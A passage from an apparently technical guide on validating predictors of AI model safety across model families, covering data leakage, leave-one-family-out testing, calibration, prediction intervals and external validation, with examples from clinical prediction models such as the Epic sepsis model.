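As the earlier example of 40 useless signals showed, holding out a family doesn't protect against choices the researcher made using the whole table. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much several such mistakes inflate AUC, using 2,047 data sets with two outcome classes. For each data set and type of leak, he compared the score from a correct five-fold cross-validation with the score from a version containing one deliberate error.

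| Error | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the data before splitting | 0.000 |
| Choosing signals before splitting, with few signals | +0.001 |
| Choosing signals before splitting, with more than one signal per ten rows | +0.018 |
| Copying some test rows into the training data (10% rate), for methods that memorize easily | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Reporting the best of ten configurations on the test data | +0.040 |
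| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.045 |

Scaling, which textbooks warn about most often, made almost no difference. Choosing a configuration by its test score mattered much more. Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one chosen at random, so some of the 0.040 gain is a real difference in quality, but he estimates that about 90% of it was luck for data sets of typical size, around 1,900 rows. The figure for random seeds is less certain, because another experiment in the same paper put the gain from ten seeds at 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, whose result doesn't depend on the seed.

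Leakage affects small tables most. When Roth cut 239 of the data sets to 50 rows each, about the size of a table of compressed models, the gain was 0.115 from choosing among configurations and 0.137 from choosing among seeds. Scaling still added only 0.005.

These figures come from ordinary tables whose rows are mostly independent. Roth tested the effect of ignoring groups on only one data set, of advertisement clicks, where ignoring them added 0.01. That result is weak evidence about model families, and he warns that the wrong kind of split may be the largest leak in grouped data. The ranking of the other errors may also change when the rows are related.

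Choosing signals using data from all the families deserves more attention than its place in Roth's table suggests. With 50 models, six signals already exceed one per ten models, and a researcher who looks inside a network can easily have thousands. Pahikkala and colleagues took 500 drug-protein pairs, added signals one at a time from about 30,000 candidates, and checked the result on 10,000 other pairs. The ordinary cross-validation score soon rose well above the true score, while the nested cross-validation score stayed close to it. All these pairs came from known drugs and proteins, so the choice of signals alone caused the gap.

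In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted when a harmless rewrite of a multiple-choice question would turn a language model's correct answer into a wrong one. Their predictor uses three numbers: how strongly the model preferred the correct answer before the rewrite, how far the rewrite moves the model's internal state at one layer, and how much that shift grows or shrinks by a later layer.

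In Hu and colleagues' paper, the "held-out families" are types of rewrite, such as adding irrelevant information or changing the sentence structure, rather than model families. There are six types, each applied to the same 500 questions. They fitted a separate predictor for each of two models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, so the scores measure performance on new rewrites and questions for a model the predictor was already fitted on.

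The split is a good crossed design for that purpose. Each round holds out one of the six types of rewrite and a fifth of the questions, then trains on the rows that involve neither and tests on the rows that involve both. Two thirds of the rows are used for training, one thirtieth for testing, and the remaining 30% are unused. The values that fill in missing data, the scaling and the weights are all computed from the training rows. The average AUC over the six types was 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma.

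Hu and colleagues chose the layers outside this process. They picked layers 52 to 54 for Qwen and 38 to 45 for Gemma after examining results at different depths on the same collection of questions, and they acknowledge that they didn't repeat the choice inside every fold. An earlier version for Qwen, which measured the change from the middle of the network to the end, had an AUC of 0.907. Some of the rise to 0.953 may come from picking layers that happened to suit these questions. To find out how much, they would have to choose the layers again in each round, using only that round's training rewrites and questions. They kept the chosen layers fixed when they applied the predictors to rewrites of questions from another collection, ReClor, and the predictors still ranked failures usefully. This result supports the choice of layers more strongly than either of the original scores does.

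Roth found that scaling over the full table is usually harmless. It doesn't change the predictions of a plain linear predictor, because the fitted weights adjust to offset any change of scale. It can matter for methods that penalize large weights or compare distances between rows. In the table of four families, the test family would supply a quarter of the data used to compute each average for scaling.

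Scaling each family by its own average to remove differences between families is a more serious mistake, because it gives the predictor information in the test that it won't have in use. You can compute and subtract an average for a test family with eight rows, but not for the first model from a new developer.

If a probe is trained on one family's responses and tested on another family's responses to the same prompts, its predictions may rely on features of those prompts. Holding out prompts and families together, as Hu and colleagues did with questions and rewrites, prevents this.

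For a model-level predictor, leakage comes from overlap between the quick measurement and the full safety test. Suppose the full test measures the refusal rate on 100 prompts and the quick measurement uses 50 of them. Even if all the models were equally safe and each refusal were an independent coin toss, the two rates would have a correlation of about 0.71 because they share half their data. This correlation would appear in every family, so splitting by family would not reveal the problem. If the two shared only ten prompts out of 2,622, the correlation would be only 0.06. The simplest remedy is to exclude the quick measurement's prompts when calculating the outcome.

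Splitting by family also doesn't remove the errors of a judge that labeled every family's responses, but new labels can help detect them. People, or a judge from an unrelated family, can relabel a sample of the held-out family's responses without seeing the original labels. If the predictor agrees with the original labels much more often than with the new ones, it has probably learned the judge's biases as well as the models' behavior.

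## Measuring performance when there are few families

A leave-one-family-out test produces a separate set of predictions for each family, and researchers should report each set separately before summarizing them. The table below shows why, using invented data for four families with eight compressed versions each. The "scheme lookup" is a baseline that predicts each version's result from the average for its quantization scheme in the training families. "Expected" is the sum of the predicted risks in a family, which gives the predicted number of unsafe versions.

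| Held-out family | Unsafe versions | AUC | AUC of scheme lookup | Expected / observed | Unsafe versions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 3.1/3 = 1.03 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| B | 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 4.2/2 = 2.10 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 |
| C | 4 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.6/4 = 0.40 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| D | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 0.9/0, undefined | None to catch | 1 of 8 |

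The predictor missed three of the four unsafe versions in family C because all its scores for that family were too low. This failure doesn't show in the overall results. The predicted number of unsafe versions was 9.8, the actual number was 9, and the average AUC was 0.86.

Medical statisticians do the same with patient data from several studies, leaving out one study at a time. They call this internal-external cross-validation, because the left-out study is external to the data used for fitting but internal to the whole collection. Royston, Parmar and Sylvester (2004), in *Construction and validation of a prognostic model across several studies*, introduced it for bladder cancer. Debray, Moons and colleagues (2013), in *A framework for developing, implementing, and evaluating clinical prediction models*, extended it to yes-or-no outcomes.

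Debray and colleagues allow researchers to drop an omitted study if the model does badly in it, provided they report this and warn that the model is unlikely to work in similar populations. Doing the same for a safety predictor is risky. Dropping family C would improve the results in the table, but researchers could then claim only that the predictor works on families unlike C, and users may have no way to tell in advance whether a new family is like C.

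### Pooled and within-family AUC

A researcher can turn these results into one AUC by calculating it within each family and averaging, or by pooling all the predictions and calculating it once. The two AUCs can differ widely because the pooled one also compares unsafe versions in one family with safe versions in another.

Suppose the unsafe versions in one family score 0.9 and 0.8 and the safe ones 0.7 and 0.6. In a second family, the unsafe versions score 0.4 and 0.3 and the safe ones 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking is perfect within each family, so the average within-family AUC is 1. In the pooled data, the second family's unsafe versions score below the first family's safe ones, so only 12 of the 16 unsafe-safe pairs are in the right order and the pooled AUC is 0.75.

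Pooling can also make a predictor look better. Suppose two families have ten versions each, with eight unsafe versions in the first and two in the second. A predictor that scores every version in the first family 0.8 and every version in the second 0.2 can't rank versions within either family, so its average within-family AUC is 0.5, but its pooled AUC is 0.80.

Pooling distorts even the AUC of a predictor with no information. If it always predicts the share of unsafe versions in the training data, it gives the first family 0.2 (the share in the second) and the second family 0.8 (the share in the first). Leaving out the less safe family lowers the unsafe share in the training data, so that family gets the lower score. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.20, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

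The within-family average is better for a user who wants to rank the versions of one new model. A user who applies a single cutoff to every family also needs scores to mean the same thing across families, but calibration and recall at that cutoff measure this more directly than a pooled AUC does.

Even within-family AUCs aren't fully comparable across families, because versions that differ a lot are easier to rank than versions that are nearly alike. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a heart disease model whose AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. Similarly, the AUC may be higher for a family that includes 2-bit versions than for one whose versions all have 6 or 8 bits, even if the predictor works equally well on both.

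With eight versions per family, each AUC is also very noisy. Family B has 12 pairs of unsafe and safe versions, so reversing the order of one pair changes its AUC by 0.08. If a family has only one unsafe version among eight, random scores give a perfect AUC one time in eight. Across four such families, the chance of at least one perfect AUC is 41%.

### Families with only one outcome

Family D has no unsafe versions to compare with its safe ones, so its AUC can't be calculated. The average of 0.86 therefore covers only three of the four families. The researcher should state this and keep family D in the table, because its false-alarm rate is still informative. A family with only unsafe versions would have a recall but no false-alarm rate.

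*Technical Report 167* (2026), a self-published study, tested whether quick signals could predict when AI judges would disagree about the safety of compressed Llama and Qwen models. The signals included the number of bits per weight and how often the first judge gave an unclear verdict. The study labeled a compressed version "judge-sensitive" if agreement between any two judges fell below 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.44 or lower for all ten held-out Llama versions, so they all had the same label and the AUC was undefined.

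Other measures can hide the problem. The area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, was a perfect 1.0 on these ten versions, but any ordering would have scored 1.0 because all ten have the same label. The report lists an AUC of 0.5 for a baseline that always predicts the more common label, and explains that this is a convention rather than a measurement. Resampling doesn't help either, since every resample would also contain only that one label.

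The Qwen test set had only five versions, and the report rightly kept it separate from the Llama set. If two of the five had been stable, for example, 20 of the 26 pairs in a pooled set would have compared a Llama version with a Qwen version. The AUC would then have mostly measured whether the predictor could tell the two families apart.

A continuous outcome avoids the problem of identical labels. Across the ten Llama versions, the report's combined signal had a rank correlation of −0.16 with the level of agreement. The report treats this as a real but underpowered signal because it has the expected sign. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.82 to 0.71, so the data are compatible with a strong relation in either direction. Changing the cutoff until both labels appear would also produce an AUC, but a researcher who does this after seeing the data can choose the cutoff that makes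 the predictor look best.

### Calibration apart from ranking

Debray and colleagues measure calibration in two ways. The first is the ratio of expected to observed outcomes (E/O), as in the table above. A ratio above 1 means the model overestimates risk. For a safety screen, a ratio below 1 is more dangerous, because unsafe versions may fall below the cutoff.

The second is the calibration slope. The researcher converts each predicted risk p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on those values. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. This is a common sign of overfitting.

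Their example shows why ranking and calibration need separate scores. It used 12 studies with 10,014 patients suspected of having deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. The share of patients who had a clot ranged from 8% to 39% across studies. The first model used only the patient's sex and whether they had recently had surgery or been bedridden. These two factors had similar effects in every study but predicted clots weakly, with an AUC between 0.55 and 0.65 in the omitted studies. E/O ranged from 0.42 to 2.38 when the model used the average level of risk from the other studies, and from 1.00 to 1.03 when the level was set from the omitted study's own share of clots.

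The second model added stronger predictors, including a blood test, and dropped sex. Its AUC was higher, between 0.73 and 0.92 in the ten studies that had measured all the predictors. But the predictors' effects differed between studies, so the same correction no longer worked. After the correction, E/O was still between 1.13 and 1.68, so the model overestimated risk in every study.

This kind of correction uses outcomes from the omitted group. To correct a safety predictor, researchers would have to run full safety tests on some versions in the new family, which the predictor was supposed to make unnecessary. They should therefore report calibration without the correction, and state how many full tests any corrected figure requires.

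A probe study has many prompts per model, so it can also plot a calibration curve of predicted against observed risk for each family. With only eight versions per family, such a curve would be mostly noise. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* presents methods for combining calibration curves across groups and showing how far a new group's curve might depart from the average.

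### Baselines for every score

A score means little without a simple alternative beside it. Three baselines suit most tables of compressed models:

- **The overall mean** predicts the average outcome of the training families for every version.
- **The scheme lookup** uses only the name of the quantization scheme.
- **The cheapest single signal** might be the number of bits per weight or the refusal rate on a handful of prompts.

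If the fitted predictor doesn't beat the baselines on new families, its other measurements add work without improving the prediction. Researchers should choose the baselines in advance and fit them in the same folds as the predictor. *Technical Report 167* required, before the test, that the predictor beat the first judge's rate of unclear verdicts, but the labels turned out to be identical, which made the comparison impossible.

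The comparison should use the difference within each family, because some families are harder than others for every method. In the opening table, the predictor's AUC is higher than the scheme lookup's by 0.07 in family A, 0.00 in B and 0.19 in C. The average gain is 0.08, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.32, so these results don't show that the predictor is better.

Counting wins gives a simpler test. Suppose the two methods were equally good and ties were impossible. With four families, the predictor would win in all of them 6% of the time, so four families can never produce a significant result on this test at the usual 5% level. With five families, it would win in all of them about 3% of the time.

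Recall also needs a baseline, because a predictor that flags every version catches all the unsafe ones. The predictor in the table flagged 11 of 32 versions (34%) and caught six of the nine unsafe ones (67%). Flagging 11 versions at random would catch 34% of the unsafe ones on average.

### A prediction interval for the next family

A confidence interval for the average score across families shows how precisely that average is estimated. A user interested in the next family needs a prediction interval, which gives the range in which performance on a new family is likely to fall.

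The calculation starts with a random-effects model, which assumes that the families' true scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². Each family k has an estimated score y<sub>k</sub>, with sampling variance s<sub>k</sub>² because the family has a limited number of rows. The estimate of μ is the average of these scores weighted by 1/(s<sub>k</sub>² + τ²), so more precise scores get more weight. The standard error of this estimate, SE, is one divided by the square root of the sum of the weights.

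The true score in a new family can differ from the estimated mean for two reasons: the family departs from the true mean, with variance τ², and the estimate of the mean is itself off, with variance SE². Adding the two variances gives the interval:

estimated mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of families. For a 95% interval, t is 4.30 with four families and 2.16 with 15, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of families grows.

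An AUC can't exceed 1, but this formula can produce an upper limit above 1. In *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017) simulated 1,000 studies of 500,000 patients each in a range of settings to see on which scale each measure is closest to normally distributed. They recommend converting each AUC to log(AUC/(1 − AUC)) and each E/O ratio to its logarithm before averaging. The calibration slope usually needs no conversion.

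The next table applies the formula to a predictor with an average AUC of 0.80. On the converted scale, the standard deviation between families and the sampling error within each family are both 0.4.

| Number of families | 95% confidence interval for the average AUC | 95% prediction interval for a new family |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| Very many | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.90 |

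With four families, the prediction interval runs from worse than guessing to nearly perfect ranking. With 15, most of the remaining width comes from real differences between families, which more data can't remove. Adding rows to the same families barely narrows the interval. Even if each of the four families had enough rows to make its AUC exact, the interval would still run from 0.37 to 0.96.

In clinical data, a model's performance in a new population can differ greatly from its average. For another version of the thrombosis model, *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* gives an average E/O of 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32. The prediction interval for a new population is 0.38 to 2.72, so the model might predict well under half the true number of clots or more than twice as many. The same paper reports that QRISK2,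 a British model of heart disease and stroke risk, had an average AUC of 0.83 across 364 medical practices. The confidence interval was 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

The same model can give the probability that performance in a new group will meet a fixed standard. *Multivariate meta-analysis of individual participant data helped externally validate the performance* defined good performance as an AUC of at least 0.7 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1. For a breast cancer model, the probability of good performance in a new population was 0.22, or 0.67 if researchers first adjusted the model to the population's baseline risk. For a thrombosis model, it was only 0.03, even with that adjustment.

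With few families, the prediction interval is unreliable. The t distribution in the formula only approximately accounts for the uncertainty in τ², and *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc modification. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual formula and several alternatives in 3,024 simulated scenarios with 3 to 100 studies. In a scenario with seven studies and large differences between them, the usual 95% intervals covered only about 80–90% of the true effects on average.

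One alternative, a parametric bootstrap, achieved about 95% coverage on average, even with three to five studies. But individual intervals were rarely close to 95%. In one scenario with five studies, 60% of them covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20–60%. The estimate of τ² causes much of this instability. In the four-family example above, a common estimator would put τ² at zero in about a third of data sets, although the true value is 0.16. The interval would then shrink to 0.63–0.90 if the average AUC were still 0.80.

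Debray and colleagues recommend at least four or five studies of reasonable size, and cite a rule of thumb that a validation study should have 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Few tables of compressed models have close to that many models with and without the outcome in each family.

### What an unbroken record can prove

Researchers can also define success in advance, for example as catching at least 90% of unsafe versions, and count the families in which the predictor succeeds. If it succeeds in a share p of all families, the chance that it succeeds in K randomly chosen ones is p<sup>K</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound on p after K successes and no failures:

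lower bound = 0.05<sup>1/K</sup>

| Families tested, all successes | Lower bound on the success rate in new families |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A predictor that fails in about half of all families could therefore still succeed in four out of four. The bound first exceeds 0.95 at 59 families if the predictor succeeds in all of them, and at 93 if it fails in one. Kaur's figure of 299 clean responses comes from the same calculation, with prompts in place of families and a success rate of 99% instead of 95%.

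The bound assumes that the tested families are a random sample of those the predictor will be used on, and that their results are independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold, because researchers usually test well-known open models, whose families are often related. Ten related families may provide no more evidence than a few unrelated ones.

The bound also doesn't account for uncertainty in each success. Catching both unsafe versions in family B counts as 100% recall, but a predictor with an independent 50% chance of catching each one would catch both a quarter of the time.

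### Choosing the unit for the interval

Researchers who calculate an interval from individual rows or responses have to decide which ones to group together. This choice matters in *RefusalBench*, which used 12,684 responses from 18 models to compare refusals by Anthropic's models with refusals by all the others. After adjusting for task type and biological risk level, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models.

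The 95% interval for this ratio was 15 to 30 when the analysis grouped responses by prompt, and 6 to 78 when it grouped them by model. The second interval is about 3.6 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. Grouping by prompt treats a model's responses to different prompts as independent evidence about the provider, but a model that refuses one prompt is more likely to refuse others. In a further analysis, differences between models accounted for about three times as much variance as differences between prompts. The RefusalBench team prefers the wider interval.

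Even the wider interval may be too narrow for a claim about providers. The four Anthropic models represent only one provider, and two of them, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, gave different results in only six of 703 matched trials. If we average the published refusal rates by provider, Anthropic ranks second of 12, behind Moonshot AI. A provider chosen at random would rank first or second 17% of the time. The high refusal rates of these four models are well established, but we can't estimate from one company how much providers differ in general.

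Claiming that a safety predictor works on new families requires an interval that groups by family. Grouping by prompt would be right for a claim about how these 18 models would respond to new prompts.

The cluster bootstrap is a popular way to calculate such an interval. It draws whole families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table, then recalculates the average score. After thousands of repetitions, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these averages. Keeping each family's rows together preserves their correlation.

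The bootstrap works poorly with few families. Resampling four families can produce only 35 different combinations, and the spread of the resulting averages is about 13% too small. The bootstrap also doesn't account for how poorly four values measure the variation between families. If family scores are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval from four families contains the true average only about 80% of the time. With 15 families, the figure is about 92%.

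In simulations, *Random effects meta‐analysis* found that confidence intervals from standard formulas were also consistently too short when there were few studies with large differences between them, and that reasonable coverage required at least ten studies. Corrected methods did better. For four equally weighted family scores, the simplest correction is to use the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives an interval of the average plus or minus 3.18 standard errors. The bootstrap interval extends only about 1.7 standard errors on each side.

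The corrected interval still treats the four scores as independent, although any two of the predictors share two of their three training families. Showing all four scores beside the interval lets readers see a failure, like the one in family C, that the average could hide.

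## External validation and the decision to rely on a predictor

A predictor can do well on every held-out family and still fail outside the study, because one team chose all the families, prompts, judge and outcome. Leave-one-family-out validation changes only which family is held out. If the prompts cover a single kind of harm, no fold tests the predictor on any other kind. The team may also have adjusted its method to families it had already seen, a limit that Saeb and colleagues acknowledged for subject-wise splits.

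External validation tests a finished predictor on data not used to build it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe the two usual forms in medicine, which test on later patients from the same place or on patients from another place. For a safety predictor, the equivalents are model families released after the predictor is finished and families that another team has collected and tested.

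Before anyone runs the full safety tests, the team freezes the predictor, including its weights, cutoff and treatment of missing values. It also writes down how it will choose the families, which prompts and judge will define the outcome, and what recall will count as success. A fixed rule, such as taking the next ten base models from developers absent from the table, stops the team from picking families that suit the predictor. The team then applies the predictor once. If it changes the predictor after seeing the results, the tested families become training data and the next test needs new ones.

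| | Leave-one-family-out | External test |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | A procedure, refitted in each round | One finished predictor with a fixed cutoff |
| Who chooses the families | The team that builds the predictor | Another team, or a rule fixed in advance |
| Prompts, judge and outcome | The same in training and testing | Can be new |
| Cost | No new safety tests | A full safety test for every new row |
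| Main weakness | Can't reveal errors common to the whole table | Usually covers few families at one point in time |

### The sepsis model

Medicine has a long record of such tests. One of the best known tested a model that warns doctors when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, sold the model. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had built and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, and hundreds of US hospitals used it.

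A University of Michigan team then tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer's figure. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions.

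The two tests differed in more than the hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The first model also used antibiotic orders as a signal. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. Splitting the data by hospital would not have revealed either problem if every hospital in the table used the same codes and signals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in later external tests.

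Epic released a second version in 2022, and it did better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But on a scale from 0 to 100, the cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one system and 29, 35 and 37 in the others. A cutoff of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases in the first system.

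All four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before using it, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning. The scores also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in each system, because the developer advises ignoring the model's output in the first hour when no blood count is available. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model needs to know about those cases too.

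### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained a neural network on X-rays from two of them, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai in New York. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.815 on patients from the third, in Indiana.

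The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network trained to recognize the hospital identified it correctly in more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two systems, so the pneumonia network could also have used the hospital as a shortcut.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only the pneumonia rates. When the rates differed about tenfold, the network scored better on new patients from the two hospitals than when the rates were equal, but it did not score better on patients from Indiana.

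The pooled score was misleading, but the network's AUCs within each site, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, gave a better estimate without any outside data. The Indiana result is close to the Mount Sinai AUC and no worse than either site's. It is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the Indiana patients had pneumonia. Averaging the AUC within families, as recommended earlier, guards against a similarly misleading score for a safety predictor.

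Van Calster and colleagues describe a related check on a network that detects hip fractures. Its AUC was 0.78 on a random test set. It fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with similar patients without fractures, and to 0.52 when they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order. A safety researcher could likewise compare unsafe versions only with safe ones of the same size and compression level, to test whether a predictor detects anything beyond those two properties.

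### Schizophrenia trials and a rival explanation

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) had unusually good data for this question, from five drug trials with 1,513 patients, all measured on the same symptom scale. They registered the study design in 2016. They used 217 baseline measurements to predict whether a patient's symptoms would be in remission after four weeks. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of remissions and non-remissions that the model identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

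| Test | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| On the same patients used for training | 0.72 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 |

Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the outcomes may depend too much on context for a model to work across trials. The 0.60 may be slightly too high, because they chose the best of 400 settings by cross-validation and reported the score from the same cross-validation.

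In a reply, *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation, arguing that 217 measurements were too many for so few patients. They pooled 18 trials and drew training and test patients at random, so differences between trials couldn't explain a poor result. With 33 measurements, a random forest model had a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Adding 104 columns of simulated noise lowered this to 0.53. A combination of five models that used only the 33 measurements reached 0.68 on three unseen trials.

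The team picked the 33 measurements partly because they looked promising in earlier analyses, which may inflate the results on the 18 trials. It withheld the other three from tuning and training. In a separate study, *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, remission models trained on one group of patients scored between 0.635 and 0.657 in another, within their cross-validation range of 0.624 to 0.69.

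The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A researcher needs more families, or direct tests on each new one, if safety signals mean different things in different families, but can drop most of the signals if the predictor has too many for its rows. Adding columns of pure noise to a small set of signals, as Hieronymus and colleagues did, shows how much the extra columns could be hurting the predictor.

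### Brain scans from unseen datasets

Brain imaging datasets differ in their scanners, patients and processing. Ju, Collas and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction*, predicted people's ages from the connections between brain regions, using six public datasets with about 3,700 people. When they mixed the datasets and held out random groups of people, every method easily beat guessing the average age for everyone. They then held out one whole dataset at a time. The table shows the best result from any method on each measure.

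| Held-out dataset | Average error in years | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cam-CAN | 11.4 | 0.46 | 0.745 |
| OASIS-3 | 6.3 | 0.20 | 0.498 |
| COBRE | 15.2 | −1.21 | 0.332 |
| ADNI | 8.9 | −1.28 | 0.286 |
| ABIDE | 33.9 | −20.30 | 0.261 |
| ADNIDOD | 5.7 | −1.08 | 0.075 |

R² was negative for four of the six datasets, even though picking the best method after the fact makes these results somewhat too favorable. The ranking transferred better than the predicted ages, as it did for Tsatsos's probes. ABIDE is an extreme case because its participants are 17 years old on average, while most people in the other datasets are adults or elderly, so the model had to predict ages that were rare in its training data.

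The error in years was smallest in ADNIDOD, although the predictions explained none of the variation in age there. Everyone in that dataset is of similar age, so even a useless prediction can't be far off. A model family whose versions all refuse about equally often would likewise produce small errors and a poor R², and neither figure alone would describe the predictor fairly.

Soliman (2026), in *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated*, tried to use IQ to predict how much 935 people moved their heads in the scanner. R² was negative at all 19 scanning sites when each was held out in turn. This is weaker evidence of a failure to transfer because the relation was slight even before sites were held out. Soliman also notes that sites differ in their average motion, which can make R² negative even when the relation within a site is real.

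### Why one external test doesn't settle the matter

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody can validate a predictor once and for all, because patients differ between places, measurement procedures vary, and both change over time. A single external test therefore shows only how the predictor performed in one setting at one time. They also reject calling a model validated because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that readers can wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use.

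One of their examples is a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 in hospital, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89. A test in only one country could have made the model look much better or much worse than its average performance.

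EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, shows how a predictor's calibration can worsen over time. At the start of a ten-year period in Britain and Ireland, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%, so the overestimate had grown from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Its AUC, which measures only how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so anyone monitoring AUC alone would have missed the change.

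All three sources of variation exist for AI models. New families differ from old ones, a judge model may be updated, and developers change how they train models to refuse. Using a predictor can also make it less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors prevent deaths among the patients a model flags, its predictions become wrong. Similarly, if developers adjust their compression until the quick signals look good, those signals may stop predicting safety.

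A lower AUC in an external test doesn't always mean the predictor has become worse. The median AUC of 104 heart disease models fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external tests. About a third of the drop came from testing on patients who were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

Van Calster and colleagues still recommend a local test before each new use, followed by monitoring, and they accept that good results in tens of varied places would be reassuring. Their rule of thumb is a sample with at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome class. This is no easier to meet than the one Debray and colleagues cite, so most external tests of model-level predictors will be able to detect only large failures.

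### Four choices for a new family

When a new model family arrives, the user can apply the predictor as it is, recalibrate it with a few direct tests, decline to use it for models unlike those in the training data, or test every version directly.

Applying the predictor unchanged requires the least work and the fewest tests. It is reasonable if both the ranking and the cutoff have worked in many families similar to the new one. The sepsis and brain scan examples suggest that the cutoff is usually less reliable than the ranking.

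Recalibration keeps the predictor's ranking but corrects its general level for the new family. The six-family example from earlier shows how much a few tests can help. There, the predictor's mean squared error on a new family was 1.11. Of this, 0.40 came from the individual version and 0.71 from not knowing the family's level. Suppose the user tests m versions of the new family and combines their average with the old prediction, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The error on the remaining versions becomes

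error = 0.40 + 1 / (1/0.71 + m/0.40)

One test reduces the error to 0.66, two reduce it to 0.56 and three to 0.51. The error was 0.44 for a family with nine versions already in the table, so the first test accounts for most of the reduction.

This works because the outcome is a number, such as a refusal rate. Yes-or-no labels carry much less information. If three randomly chosen versions all turn out safe, up to 63% of the family could still be unsafe at the usual 95% confidence level. Shifting the predictions up or down also can't fix a signal that points the wrong way within the family, and Debray and colleagues' second thrombosis model still overestimated risk after this kind of correction. Spreading the direct tests over the range of predicted scores gives the user a chance to detect a wrong slope. In a family of eight versions, testing three directly leaves at most five tests that the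 predictor can replace.

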